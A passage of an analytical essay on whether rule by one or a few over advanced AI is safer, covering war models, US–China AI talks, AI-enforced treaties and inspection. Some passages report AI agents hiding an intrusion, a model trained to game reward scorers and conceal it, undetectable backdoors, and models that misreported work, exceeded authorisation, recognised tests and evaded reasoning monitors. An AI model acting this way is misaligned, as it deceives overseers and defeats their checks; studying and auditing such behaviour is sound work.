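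Each ruler might also have an AI adviser that could explain that war would probably be a disaster and find a deal that everyone preferred. Such advice should prevent many wars that start from confusion. It wouldn't stop B from attacking in the preventive case, because an excellent adviser would tell B that attacking was its best option.

As with purges, the rulers' values affect this danger more than their number does. In the preventive case, a satiable B might let A become dominant if it thought A would probably leave it 1 per cent of the world. That share is worth 95 to B, while an even chance of total victory, minus 10 for losses from fighting, is worth 40. B needs to be about 42 per cent sure that A will be generous. If B's values were linear, 1 per cent would be worth 1, and B would fight even if it were sure of getting that share.

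### The US–China talks of autumn 2026

China and the United States, the two governments most likely to fight over advanced AI, have begun to discuss its dangers. On 24 September 2026, China's commerce ministry announced that they had held their first dialogue on AI as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). By the end of President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that week, they had agreed to hold another exchange in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

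The United States and China describe their agreement in slightly different terms, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House calls the talks a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and the Chinese government calls them an AI dialogue. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported that China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording but kept its own.

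The AI incident channel planned by the US and China could prevent a war that begins with a mistake. Earlier in 2026, nearly 700 AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide what they had done. If agents like these broke into a Chinese power grid, Beijing might assume that Washington had ordered an attack. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gives the example of an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, points out that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on which ones to share.

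On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described plans to take the dialogue further when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the following week. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of the technology. He also warned against illusions about their differences. At the September meeting, Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

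These plans deal mainly with accidents and misunderstandings. They don't limit how fast either side can advance, or assure the weaker side about what the stronger one will do with a decisive lead. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the results may already be close to the most that relations between the United States and China allow. He thinks the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. That belief makes an agreement to slow down harder to reach, though in the preventive model it also gives China less reason to attack.

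### War before and after power is shared

A war during the struggle for power would probably be between states, or between a government and someone trying to overthrow it. It could happen whether one ruler or several emerged, so it isn't an objection to rule by a few itself. An attempt to establish rule by one might be more likely to cause such a war, because rivals have most to fear from a project that would leave them with nothing. Merging a country's AI companies into a single national project might therefore alarm foreign rivals.

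Wars over who will rule are especially hard to settle. In *Fighting Rather than Bargaining*, Fearon notes that the Allies in the Second World War made no serious offers to Germany, largely because they didn't believe Hitler would keep a deal. But he adds that long wars in which neither side trusts the other often end in negotiated settlements, so a war that starts because the rivals can't commit to a deal need not continue until only one ruler remains.

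Only rule by a few carries a risk of war between rulers after power is shared, mostly when they have separate AI systems. Each of these rulers may have sole control of their own territory, much like personalist dictators, who seem to start more wars than leaders with powerful civilian colleagues. But the fastest technological changes might be over by then. If every ruler had reached roughly the same technical limits, nobody would be about to pull ahead, which would remove the main reason for preventive war.

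The harm from such a war would depend on what it left behind. In the favourable case of the earlier auction model, the future is worth 0.48 with five rulers and 0.25 with one. If war destroyed everything of value, a 48 per cent chance of war would cancel the advantage of having five rulers. If it instead destroyed only a tenth of the resources and left one typical ruler in charge, the chance would have to be about 90 per cent, because the result would be only slightly worse than having one ruler from the start. But the winner might well be worse than a typical ruler, since whoever attacked without warning would be the most likely to win. If the winner's rule were worth only 0.10, a 61 per cent chance of war would cancel the advantage.

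## Agreements that AI systems could enforce

Rulers who can't trust each other to keep a deal can end up at war even when the deal would benefit them all. A small group of rulers might overcome this commitment problem by giving the deal to an AI system that would carry it out even if some of them later changed their minds.

In the earlier example of a preventive war, fighting was worth 4 to ruler B, and a permanent equal split with A would have been worth 5. Suppose an AI could hold A to the split, but might fail in any year and leave B with nothing from then on. B should accept the split if the chance of failure is below about 2.8 per cent a year. Imperfect enforcement could therefore prevent this war, although a treaty with a 2.8 per cent annual failure rate has only about an even chance of lasting 25 years.

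### Why an AI might keep a promise longer than people do

Human institutions drift partly because their founders die and their successors want different things. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue that this could be prevented by artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They think people could use AGI to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They discuss what would be feasible and say little about whether anybody would want it.

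Their argument has three parts, and the first concerns memory. A written treaty can't cover questions its writers didn't foresee, but rulers could store an AI mind that had spent a long time discussing awkward cases with them. Computers can copy such a mind exactly and correct errors by comparing copies. If each copy independently has a 1 per cent chance of getting some piece of data wrong, the majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03 per cent of the time, and the majority of nine is wrong about one time in 80 million. Keeping the copies far apart protects them from earthquakes and bombs.

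Carrying out the goals is harder, because an AI that runs anything has to keep learning, which might change its goals. Finnveden and colleagues suggest restarting an untouched copy of the original system whenever a difficult or important question comes up. They also suggest putting the question to many copies with different experiences and taking a majority vote. Voting removes random drift but doesn't help if one clever argument would mislead every copy in the same way. A very cautious institution could refuse to consider such arguments, even if that meant halting progress in philosophy. Finnveden and colleagues are less sure of this part than of the others. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, but they can't rule out every source of drift.

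The institution also has to survive its enemies, and it is assumed to start with uncontested military and economic dominance. Five rulers who controlled nearly everything could give it that dominance, but four of them might not be able to without the fifth.

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by MacAskill, turns this idea into a procedure for a single dominant power that wants to make a constitution permanent. The power trains an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. It then designs all military and police AI to obey the constitution and to consult the AGI in disputes. It stores copies of the AGI in several places and periodically reloads the original to check that the working systems haven't drifted. MacAskill compares this check to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton, rather than the Supreme Court, what the American constitution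 means. Two countries could enforce a treaty in much the same way, but each would need proof that all the other's military and police AI obeyed the treaty.

### Agreeing on the terms

Rulers can agree to a simple term and still disagree about what it means. For example, they might promise not to attack one another without settling whether that forbids one of them from persuading another's population to revolt. An AI could raise thousands of such questions before anybody signed, which should prevent many later disputes. But raising them could also stop the rulers from reaching a deal, since negotiators sometimes agree only by leaving the hardest question vague.

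Rulers who share one AI also have to decide how much weight it gives to each of them. The obvious method is to fix the weights at the start and have the AI maximise the weighted total of the rulers' satisfaction. The economist John Harsanyi showed that efficient agreements take this form when the parties have the same beliefs. An agreement is efficient, or Pareto-optimal, if no change would improve one party's expected outcome without worsening another's.

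*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) showed that fixed weights are not enough when the parties' beliefs differ. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates this with Alice and Bob, who own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30, or 27. Both prefer the second policy, although neither cares about the colour. It is better for both only if each is more than two-thirds sure of their prediction. At 60 per cent, for example, each would expect only 18.

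In general, an efficient AI starts with some weight *w* for each ruler and multiplies it by the probability that the ruler's beliefs gave to everything the AI has since observed:

current weight ∝ *w* × *P*(observations, according to that ruler)

It also uses each ruler's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that ruler. Over time, the rulers whose predictions come true gain influence.

Suppose A and B begin with equal weights and disagree about how often AI will make a major advance. A thinks it will happen in 80 per cent of years and B thinks 40 per cent, and both treat the years as independent. After one year with an advance, the ratio of their weights is 0.8 to 0.4, so A has 67 per cent of the total. If the first year has no advance, the ratio is 0.2 to 0.6 and A has 25 per cent. The table shows their weights after ten years.

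| Years with a major advance, out of ten | A's weight | B's weight |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2% | 98% |
| 6 | 44% | 56% |
| 8 | 97% | 3% |

The share of output a ruler gets for a given weight depends on the rulers' values. If each ruler's satisfaction grows with the logarithm of their resources, the AI divides each year's output in proportion to the weights, so a ruler with 3 per cent of the weight gets 3 per cent of the output. If both rulers' satisfaction grows linearly with their resources, the AI gives all of a year's output to whoever has more weight, so a single year can be enough to leave the other with nothing.

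An efficient agreement between equals can therefore turn into something close to rule by one within a decade, without anybody breaking it. Both rulers would have welcomed this in advance because each expected to win, but they can't both be right. Alice and Bob each expect 27 from their bet, yet the robot can produce only 30 in total for the two of them, and an even split would have produced 40. Rulers who want to keep sharing power should probably limit how far the weights can move, even though each will expect to do worse under the limit.

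The loser of such a bet also has a strong incentive to back out. Critch and Russell point out that the arrangement helps only if the parties still uphold the contract after its bets are settled. They also assume that each party knows what the other believes, and they leave the case where the parties keep some control over the AI for later work. For example, a ruler who can slow down AI research can help a prediction of slow progress come true. In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a simple agent that follows the rule, but they tested it only in a simple environment.

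### Building the enforcer

The rulers might not need a shared AI if each could read the code of the others' systems. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described program equilibrium, in which each player hands over a program that reads the other player's program before acting.

Suppose two rulers each decide whether to attack. If both hold back, each gets 3, and if both attack, each gets 1. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5 and the victim gets 0. Ordinarily each does better by attacking, whatever the other does. But suppose each submits a program to make the decision, and the program holds back if the other program is identical to it and attacks otherwise. Both then get 3. A ruler who submits any other program provokes an attack and gets 1 at most.

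Requiring identical programs is fragile, because two teams could write programs that do the same thing with different code and end up at war. Caspar Oesterheld proposed a sturdier version in 2019. In, say, 5 per cent of cases, his program holds back without checking the other program. Otherwise it simulates what the other program would do against it and copies the result. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, until one of the simulations holds back without checking. This takes 20 rounds on average, and every program in the chain then copies that result and holds back too. A ruler who always attacks gets only 1.2 on average against this program, compared with 3 from peace.

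Tennenholtz also showed that many outcomes, including very unequal ones, can be program equilibria. Programs that read each other's code can therefore enforce a bargain, but the parties must still choose which one. Today's AI models consist of billions of numbers that nobody can read like a set of rules. A short, readable program could still control the weapons and use the larger models only for advice, but it would have to rely on those models for facts, such as whether an attack had begun.

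If the rulers prefer a single enforcing AI, whoever does most of the building could make it secretly loyal to themselves. The ruler with the most advanced technology would be the obvious builder, but also the one the others had most reason to fear. One safeguard is for all the rulers to agree on the training data and code, run the training separately and check that the resulting models match exactly. This would expose a change made outside the agreed process, but not a loyalty hidden in the agreed data.

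### Letting every ruler inspect it

Researchers have begun to test whether inspectors can find a hidden objective. In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic reported that they had trained a language model to exploit known flaws in the systems that score AI answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. In July 2025 Anthropic reported that an AI investigator working on the same model found the objective in 13 per cent of attempts, or 42 per cent when it pooled the findings of many investigations.

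These results are encouraging for rulers willing to let rivals inspect everything, but much less so for those who would only let rivals question the finished system. The model's makers also designed it to be a fair puzzle, whereas a ruler planting a loyalty would be trying to defeat the inspectors, perhaps with better AI than theirs. *Here Are The Pathways*, a forum post on routes to AI catastrophe, lists audits for secret loyalties as a possible remedy but describes AI-enabled coups as a newly formulated threat with little empirical research on it.

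Some secret loyalties may be impossible to find by inspection. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor, a secret trigger that changes its behaviour, which nobody could feasibly detect by questioning the model. For some simple kinds of model, the backdoor stays hidden even from inspectors who can see all the weights. Nobody has shown the same for large language models, but a ruler about to hand over an army would want stronger evidence that the model has no backdoor.

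Having several inspectors helps only if they don't all miss the same things. If five rulers each ran an audit with an independent 75 per cent chance of catching a hidden loyalty, the chance of all five missing it would be about one in 1,000. If they all used the same method, that chance could be as high as one in four.

An enforcing AI also has to stay within its authority when nobody has tampered with it, and current models don't do so reliably. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety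 systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

An AI with that fault might defend a treaty by doing things the treaty didn't allow, then give the rulers a false account of them. OpenAI's tests found the problem and the company gave up a planned release because of it, which is a good sign. But OpenAI was judging its own product by its own standard, and rival rulers would each want to set the tests themselves.

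Seven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their access to the internet. On most tests of whether it follows its users' intentions, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, released in early September. But when reporting on its work, it more often left out obstacles it had met, and Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) notes that it showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. OpenAI's safety document, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, adds that in some tests the new model was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

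Those last two findings matter most for inspection. If a model can tell a test from real life, its good behaviour in a thousand simulated crises is weak evidence of how it would behave in a real one. Inspectors would then have to rely on understanding the model's internal workings. MacAskill thinks future advances could make this possible "in principle at least", but that falls far short of a method two hostile governments could use.

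### Handing over weapons and computing power

An enforcer that has passed every inspection can't enforce anything until it controls enough force, and each ruler will be nervous about giving up force before the other does. They could do it in small steps. Suppose rulers A and B each have 50 units of military strength and take turns transferring 5 to the enforcer. Neither ever falls more than 5 units behind the other. After four transfers each, the enforcer has 40 units and each ruler has 30, so neither could defeat it alone. After six transfers each, the enforcer has 60 units to their combined 40 and could defeat both together.

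The greater risk is that a ruler hides some forces. Suppose the enforcer ends up with 90 units of force and ruler A has hidden 10. If A's hidden force doubles every four months and the enforcer's doesn't grow, A catches up in about 13 months. The enforcer therefore has to keep developing its own weapons or be able to stop everyone else from developing theirs.

Rulers who don't want to hand control to an AI could keep it themselves and make sure that none of them can use it alone. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a secret code so that only a group of the right size can recover it. Suppose the code is 7 and any two rulers should be able to recover it. A device picks a line that starts at 7, such as *y* = 3*x* + 7, and gives each ruler the line's height at a different point. The first ruler gets the height at *x* = 1, which is 10, the second gets the height at *x*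 = 2, which is 13, and so on. Any two of these points are enough to draw the line and read off the 7, but a single point could lie on a line from any starting number. To require three rulers, the device uses a parabola instead. Real systems use a kind of arithmetic in which too few points reveal nothing about the code, and they can let rulers approve an order without putting the whole code together in one place.

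A system that needs every ruler's approval will often be unable to act, because people are sometimes ill, asleep or out of contact. If each of five rulers is independently unavailable 5 per cent of the time, a system that needs all five can act only 77 per cent of the time, while one that needs any three can act 99.9 per cent of the time. Letting any one ruler switch off the shared defences is also risky, because a ruler planning an attack would do that first.

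Shared keys also fail to protect the weapons if the AI acts without an order, or if one ruler tricks two others into approving something. To catch this, all the rulers would need to see what the AI was doing. OpenAI has built something similar for its own use. According to Infobae, this central system, called Control Room, monitors the tasks OpenAI's models are carrying out and can halt them. But a single company controls it, whereas rival rulers would each want their own view of what the AI was doing and an agreed rule for halting a task.

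The rulers would also have to check that nobody was training a secret rival to the enforcer. Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips, and the owner would have to produce a training record that accounted for every snapshot. If a ruler used 1 per cent of declared chips for a forbidden project, a random sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of those chips. Undeclared chips are harder to find, but so few factories make the most advanced chips that inspectors could count the chips as they leave.

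In 2025 Mauricio Baker and colleagues reviewed ways for states to check one another's large AI projects. They found six largely independent approaches: security features inside chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to chips, and three methods that rely on people, such as protection for whistleblowers. They thought these could eventually work, but some of the technology didn't yet exist and some hadn't been tested against determined cheating. The US–China talks on AI haven't produced inspections of this kind.

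### Who may change the terms

An agreement meant to last for centuries will contain mistakes, so the rulers have to decide who can correct them. Suppose each of five rulers has a 90 per cent chance of accepting a change that fixes a mistake and a 20 per cent chance of accepting a harmful change.

| Votes needed to change the terms | A good change passes | A harmful change passes |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 99% | 6% |
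| Four of five | 92% | 0.7% |
| Five of five | 59% | 0.03% |

Requiring four of the five rulers to approve a change looks like a reasonable compromise in this example, except that it would let four rulers expel the fifth. Changes to membership and to the voting rule itself would therefore need unanimity.

Unanimity among the original rulers becomes impossible once one of them dies. The others could fill the empty seat, let the dead ruler's chosen heir take it or consult an AI that imitates the dead ruler. Each option gives somebody a motive to commit murder or to keep a rival from controlling a seat. The enforcing AI would also have to decide what counts as consent. A ruler who votes for a change under threat hasn't really agreed to it, and a ruler whose AI adviser spent ten years persuading them may not have either.

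Some terms could be harder to change than others. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could resist all change except from a few sources its founders endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Rulers could make the ban on attacking one another almost permanent and leave the use of distant galaxies undecided for a thousand years. They could also begin with a treaty that expires after ten years. But MacAskill warns that leaders who are secure for 10 years can use that time to become secure for the next 20, and then use those 20 years to become secure for the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". A temporary treaty among five rulers might become permanent in the same way, without anyone deciding that it should.

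### Verifying before anybody trusts anybody

The most common objection is that this is circular. Rulers want an enforcing AI because they don't trust one another, but to build one they have to let rivals into their data centres, and to inspect it they have to trust whoever made their AI inspection tools. Inspection also reveals weaknesses, so a rival who has studied the enforcer's weights to check its loyalty is better placed than others to fool it.

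It is somewhat reassuring that governments have inspected each other's missile factories despite mutual distrust. Under a 1987 missile treaty, American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors watched the gates of one in Utah. But they were looking for missiles too large to smuggle out, whereas somebody could carry a stolen or altered AI model on a drive in a pocket. The rulers might do better to start with agreements that need little trust, such as counting chips, and give the enforcer more responsibility after each successful inspection.

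The strongest ruler may not want a deal. A ruler who has a 95 per cent chance of winning a war, and who would lose a tenth of what is at stake by fighting, can expect to get 85 per cent of it without a deal. Even a perfectly reliable enforcer would not make an equal split attractive to that ruler. An enforcer can hold the parties to a bargain, but the terms will reflect how strong each party was when it signed.

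An early agreement would therefore probably be more equal. Rivals who don't know which of them will pull ahead have a reason to insure one another, especially if their values are satiable. Unfortunately, an AI that can police every army on Earth will probably exist only after somebody has built very advanced AI, and by then everybody may know who is ahead. This seems to me the weakest point in the case for AI-enforced agreements. The best answer, though a modest one, is that rivals could agree early on inspections and a shared chain of command, using technology they already have, and promise to build the enforcer together later, although that promise would be unenforceable for a while.

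### Mistakes and exclusions that last

If an agreement can't be broken or amended, its errors are permanent. Suppose the rulers leave out any protection for digital minds because in the first year none of them believes that such minds can suffer. Suppose also that the agreement can be amended, and that each year there is a 2 per cent chance that the rulers correct the omission and a 0.1 per cent chance that the agreement collapses because it is open to change. The chance that they correct the omission before the agreement collapses is then about 95 per cent. If the two annual chances were swapped, it would be about 5 per cent. Permanent terms make sense only if the rulers are more likely to spoil a good agreement than to improve a bad one, and rulers who have just won a struggle for power seem unlikely to have got everything right.

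For people outside the ruling group, the agreement may be worse than the rivalry it replaces. Finnveden and colleagues describe how a dominant institution could protect itself by watching people closely enough to stop them from building powerful weapons, founding a competing institution or leaving for unclaimed parts of space. An enforcer built by five rulers would have the same reasons to do this. Outsiders have also sometimes gained when rulers fell out and one of them needed allies, and an agreement that reliably prevents rulers from falling out would remove that opportunity.

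But a permanent agreement can also protect outsiders. A ruler who cares about them could refuse to sign unless it guaranteed their rights, and the other rulers could never repeal those rights without that ruler's vote. A lone ruler could use the same technology to guarantee people's rights forever, but nobody would have the leverage to demand it.

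## Combining the effects into one estimate

Five rulers might do more good than one, but they might also stop sharing power or destroy everything in a fight. A short calculation puts these possibilities on one scale, where 1 is the best achievable future and 0 is a future no better than an empty universe.

Let *V*₁ be the expected value of the future under one ruler. Let *V*₅ be its expected value under five rulers who go on sharing power until they have made the irreversible decisions, and let *s* be the chance that they do share it for that long. If they don't, one of them ends up ruling alone and the future is worth *V*₁ again. Finally, let *w* be the added chance of a ruinous conflict, which leaves a future worth 0. The expected value with five rulers is then

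(1 − *w*) × [*sV*₅ + (1 − *s*)*V*₁]

The part in square brackets is what peace is worth, allowing for the chance that sharing fails, and 1 − *w* is the chance of peace. Five rulers are better than one if the whole expression is greater than *V*₁, which means that

*w* < 1 − *V*₁ / [*sV*₅ + (1 − *s*)*V*₁]

The right-hand side is the break-even risk, the most added danger of conflict that five rulers could bring and still be worth having.

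Neither the formula nor the results below come from a published source. The values of *V*₁ and *V*₅ come mainly from the auction model of bodhisattvas, rivals and easygoers. An *s* of 0.5 corresponds to a 1 per cent yearly risk of collapse if the rulers take about 70 years to make their decisions. Nobody has measured *w*, though the danger seems greatest when rulers have separate AI systems and one is about to pull ahead.

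The added risk also differs from the total risk, because a struggle to become sole ruler could itself cause a war. Suppose that struggle has a 20 per cent chance of destroying civilisation. Establishing rule by five has only a 15 per cent chance of doing so, but the five then have a further 10 per cent chance of destroying one another and civilisation with them. Civilisation survives 80 per cent of the time with one ruler and 76.5 per cent with five, so *w* is only about 4 per cent. If the five were unlikely enough to destroy one another, *w* would be negative.

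### Four cases

The table gives the break-even risk for four sets of values and three chances that sharing lasts.

| Case | *V*₁ | *V*₅ | *s* = 0.1 | *s* = 0.5 | *s* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Good rulers are common | 0.25 | 0.48 | 8% | 32% | 45% |
| (b) As in (a), but the five are mostly alike | 0.25 | 0.30 | 2% | 9% | 15% |
| (c) Good rulers are rare | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 29% | 67% | 78% |
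| (d) As in (c), but any peaceful future is worth at least 0.3 | just over 0.3 | just over 0.3 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

In case (a), a quarter of potential rulers are good and another quarter are rivals. With *s* at 0.5, peace among five rulers is worth 0.365, so five rulers are better than one if they add less than about a 32 per cent risk of ruin. Spread evenly over 70 years, that is just over 0.5 per cent a year. If there is an 80 per cent chance that all five are the same type, as in case (b), the limit on added risk falls to 9 per cent, or about 0.14 per cent a year.

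In case (c), only one potential ruler in 10,000 is good. A single ruler will almost certainly waste the future, so there is little for a war to destroy, and five rulers remain the better choice unless the risk of ruin exceeds 67 per cent.

In case (d), good rulers are just as rare, but every peaceful future has a value of at least 0.3, perhaps because ordinary pleasant lives count for a lot even if nobody in power pursues the ideal. Having a good ruler therefore matters much less than peace. Five rulers who kept sharing power would raise the expected value only from 0.30007 to 0.30035. With *s* at 0.5, the gain is half as large, and an added risk of about 1 in 2,000 would cancel it.

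If rulers have linear values and can't trade, *V*₅ equals *V*₁. The break-even risk is then zero whatever the value of *s*, so any added risk of conflict makes rule by one better than rule by a few.

The choice between cases (c) and (d) depends on what an ordinary bad ruler would do with the universe. Commenters on Davidson's note on the forum LessWrong disagreed about this. One argued that power-seekers rarely have strong preferences about other galaxies, so a dictator might make life bad nearby while most of the universe turned out "pretty good". Another replied that many people have ugly ideas about how everyone ought to live. A ruler who wanted to survive as long as physics allowed might also send machines to turn all reachable matter into stored energy, leaving nothing for anyone else.

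They also disagreed about whether a ruler would keep other people alive. One commenter said that once people's physical needs are met, most of what they want involves other people, whether that is love or having everyone cower in fear. The reply was that AI companions could be funnier, friendlier and more attractive than humans, so an uncaring dictator might prefer them. Even if the first commenter is right, a ruler's need for people to cower is a weak reason to set the minimum at 0.3.

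### Five times better, or better by a lot

Case (c) has the highest break-even risk in the table but almost the smallest gain. Five rulers who kept sharing power would be five times as good as one, yet would add only 0.0004. In case (a) they would be less than twice as good but would add 0.23, more than 500 times as much.

The break-even risk depends only on *s* and the ratio of *V*₅ to *V*₁. Those are enough if the only choice is between one ruler and five. But people who work on reducing concentrated power have other options, so the size of the gain also matters to them.

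Suppose they could instead try to spread power among millions of people, which is worth 0.5 in the auction model if it stays peaceful and lasts. In case (a), with *s* at 0.5, replacing one ruler with five is worth as much as a 46 per cent chance of replacing one ruler with millions. In case (c), it is worth as much as a 0.04 per cent chance. Someone who believes case (c) should therefore care far more about whether millions rule than about whether one person or five do.

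The difference also matters to somebody who is unsure which case is true. They should average *V*₁ and *V*₅ across the cases, rather than average the break-even risks of 32 and 67 per cent. If cases (a) and (c) are equally likely, *V*₁ averages 0.125 and *V*₅ averages 0.24, so the break-even risk is still about 32 per cent. Case (c) hardly affects the result because so little is at stake in it. If (a) and (d) are equally likely instead, the break-even risk falls to about 17 per cent.

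Averaging over Forethought's whole range for how common good people are gave values of about 0.02 for one ruler and 0.06 for five, so the break-even risk is about 50 per cent.

A large ratio also matters less if the worst outcome is worth less than zero. If a ruinous conflict left so much suffering that the future was worth −1, the break-even risk would fall from 32 per cent to about 8 per cent in case (a), and from 67 per cent to about 0.02 per cent in case (c).

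### Effects that the formula leaves out

The formula ignores threats, which count only against shared rule. If bad things matter ten times as much as good ones, the advantage of five rulers over one disappears in case (a) when about 2 per cent of resources go to carrying out threats. In case (c), it disappears at 0.004 per cent.

The formula also assumes that when power-sharing collapses, the survivor is no worse than a typical lone ruler, but someone who survives a series of purges may well be worse. If the survivor's rule is worth 0.10 instead of 0.25, the break-even risk in case (a) falls from 32 to 14 per cent. In case (b), one ruler is then better than five even if the five never fight.

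Errors in the inputs are probably correlated too. Rulers with very different values are the most useful to have, but they may also be the most likely to go to war. Suppose the five rulers are equally likely to be independent rivals with a 30 per cent risk of ruin or near-copies of one another who never fight and do no better than a single ruler. Putting the average inputs into the formula gives 0.261. Averaging the results for each possibility instead gives 0.253, so about three-quarters of the apparent gain over 0.25 disappears. With *s* at 0.5, five independent rivals are better than the five peaceful colleagues of case (b) only if the rivals' risk of ruin is below about 25 per cent.

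The treatment of people outside the ruling group barely affects the estimate. On a linear view, one galaxy hardly counts, so the result is practically the same whether everyone now alive ends up in comfort or in a prison camp. Most people would want to consider that treatment separately, and having more rulers could make it better or worse. 80,000 Hours notes that leaders guaranteed to stay in power forever would have no rational reason to torture dissidents, though spite or fanaticism might still move them. Five rulers who feared one another would still have some rational reasons to torture dissidents, but they could also object to one another's spite, whereas a single ruler would face no objection from anyone with power.

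Fairness hardly separates the two outcomes. 80,000 Hours points out that on some philosophical views, justice and a political voice matter in themselves, but five rulers would deny that voice to nearly all of the world's 8 billion people, as one ruler would. Legitimacy may separate the outcomes more, depending on how the rulers gained power. Five elected leaders who agree to control AI jointly have a better claim to rule than one general who seized control of it, but five plotters don't have a better claim than one elected president.

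### Published judgements

Forethought's work on moral diversity gives the most explicit published estimate of the best number of powerholders, roughly 10,000 to a million, assuming they differ from one another as much as randomly chosen people do. The benefits of finding rare good people and of funding shared moral goods keep growing until there are about a million powerholders. Most of the benefit of better reflection comes by about 10,000, which is also the point at which destroyers make adding more powerholders harmful.

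The writer warns that the results are very sensitive to guesses about how common each type of person is, and that they depend on whether large numbers of people can coordinate. The writer also notes that the piece leaves out the unfairness of concentrated power, the illegitimacy of coups and the bad character of the people likely to carry them out. These factors mostly favour spreading power further, so the writer's overall best guess is above the modelled range.

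The risk of war, by contrast, counts against adding rulers. Forethought mentions that diversity makes conflict more likely, but its models include only rare destroyers, not wars between ordinary rulers or the chance that sharing collapses. Suppose value is near zero with one ruler and grows by the same amount with every tenfold increase in rulers, up to a million. Going from 10 rulers to 100 then doubles the value, which is worthwhile unless it adds a 50 per cent risk of ruin. Going from 100,000 to a million adds only a fifth, so a 17 per cent risk cancels the gain. Allowing for war would therefore lower the top of Forethought's range before it weakened the case for having more than a handful of rulers.

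The same curve suggests that going from one ruler to five gives about an eighth of the benefit of going from one to a million. That fits Forethought's conclusion that coups by small groups are more important to prevent than milder concentrations of power, such as rising wealth inequality. In its work on moral public goods, Forethought also tentatively favours spreading power relatively widely and giving people better ways to coordinate.

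Seth Herd reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?*, his debate with cousin_it, he argues that the fewer people who control very advanced AI at first, the better. His estimates explain much of the disagreement, because someone as optimistic as he is about a lone ruler has little to gain from adding others and a lot to lose. If one secure ruler has a 90 per cent chance of producing a good future, and five lasting rulers would be certain to produce one, the break-even risk is about 5 per cent with *s* at 0.5. If the lone ruler's chance is 99 per cent, the break-even risk falls to about 0.5 per cent. Herd doesn't make this calculation himself.

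Two qualifications bring him closer to the other side. He objects mainly to rivals with separate systems, not to a cooperative group sharing one AI. He also says he would be undecided between concentrating and spreading power if he weren't worried about AI that escapes human control. AI that reliably obeys would mostly remove that worry, and with it part of his case for fewer rulers.

In the same debate, cousin_it prefers many owners of AI to a few, because he expects defences to improve along with weapons. For example, somebody else's AI could cure a virus made in a basement, and police drones could shoot down an assassin's drone. A commenter objected that this relies on every future weapon favouring the defender. If there were 20 such weapons and each had an independent 95 per cent chance of favouring the defender, the chance that all of them would is only 36 per cent. This risk matters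 far more for Forethought's 10,000 rulers than for five, who could inspect one another much more easily.

Other writers rarely distinguish rule by one from rule by a few. Davidson treats takeover by one person or a small group as a single danger, and the comments on his note mostly compare human rulers with AI ones. 80,000 Hours says the risk of war between great powers would disappear if one country held all the power, but warns that the contest for that power could lead powerful people to take bigger risks.

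A contributor to an online discussion of that profile, *New 80k problem profile: extreme power concentration*, considers what is special about a single dictator, who might be very idiosyncratic or never reflect on their values. Most of the value of the future would then be lost. If so, the contributor argues, power grabs are the most important route to prevent, because it is hard to end up with one person in charge without them. The contributor calls both this argument and the opposite one, that any dictator would eventually reflect and pursue the good, "galaxy-brained", and quantifies neither.
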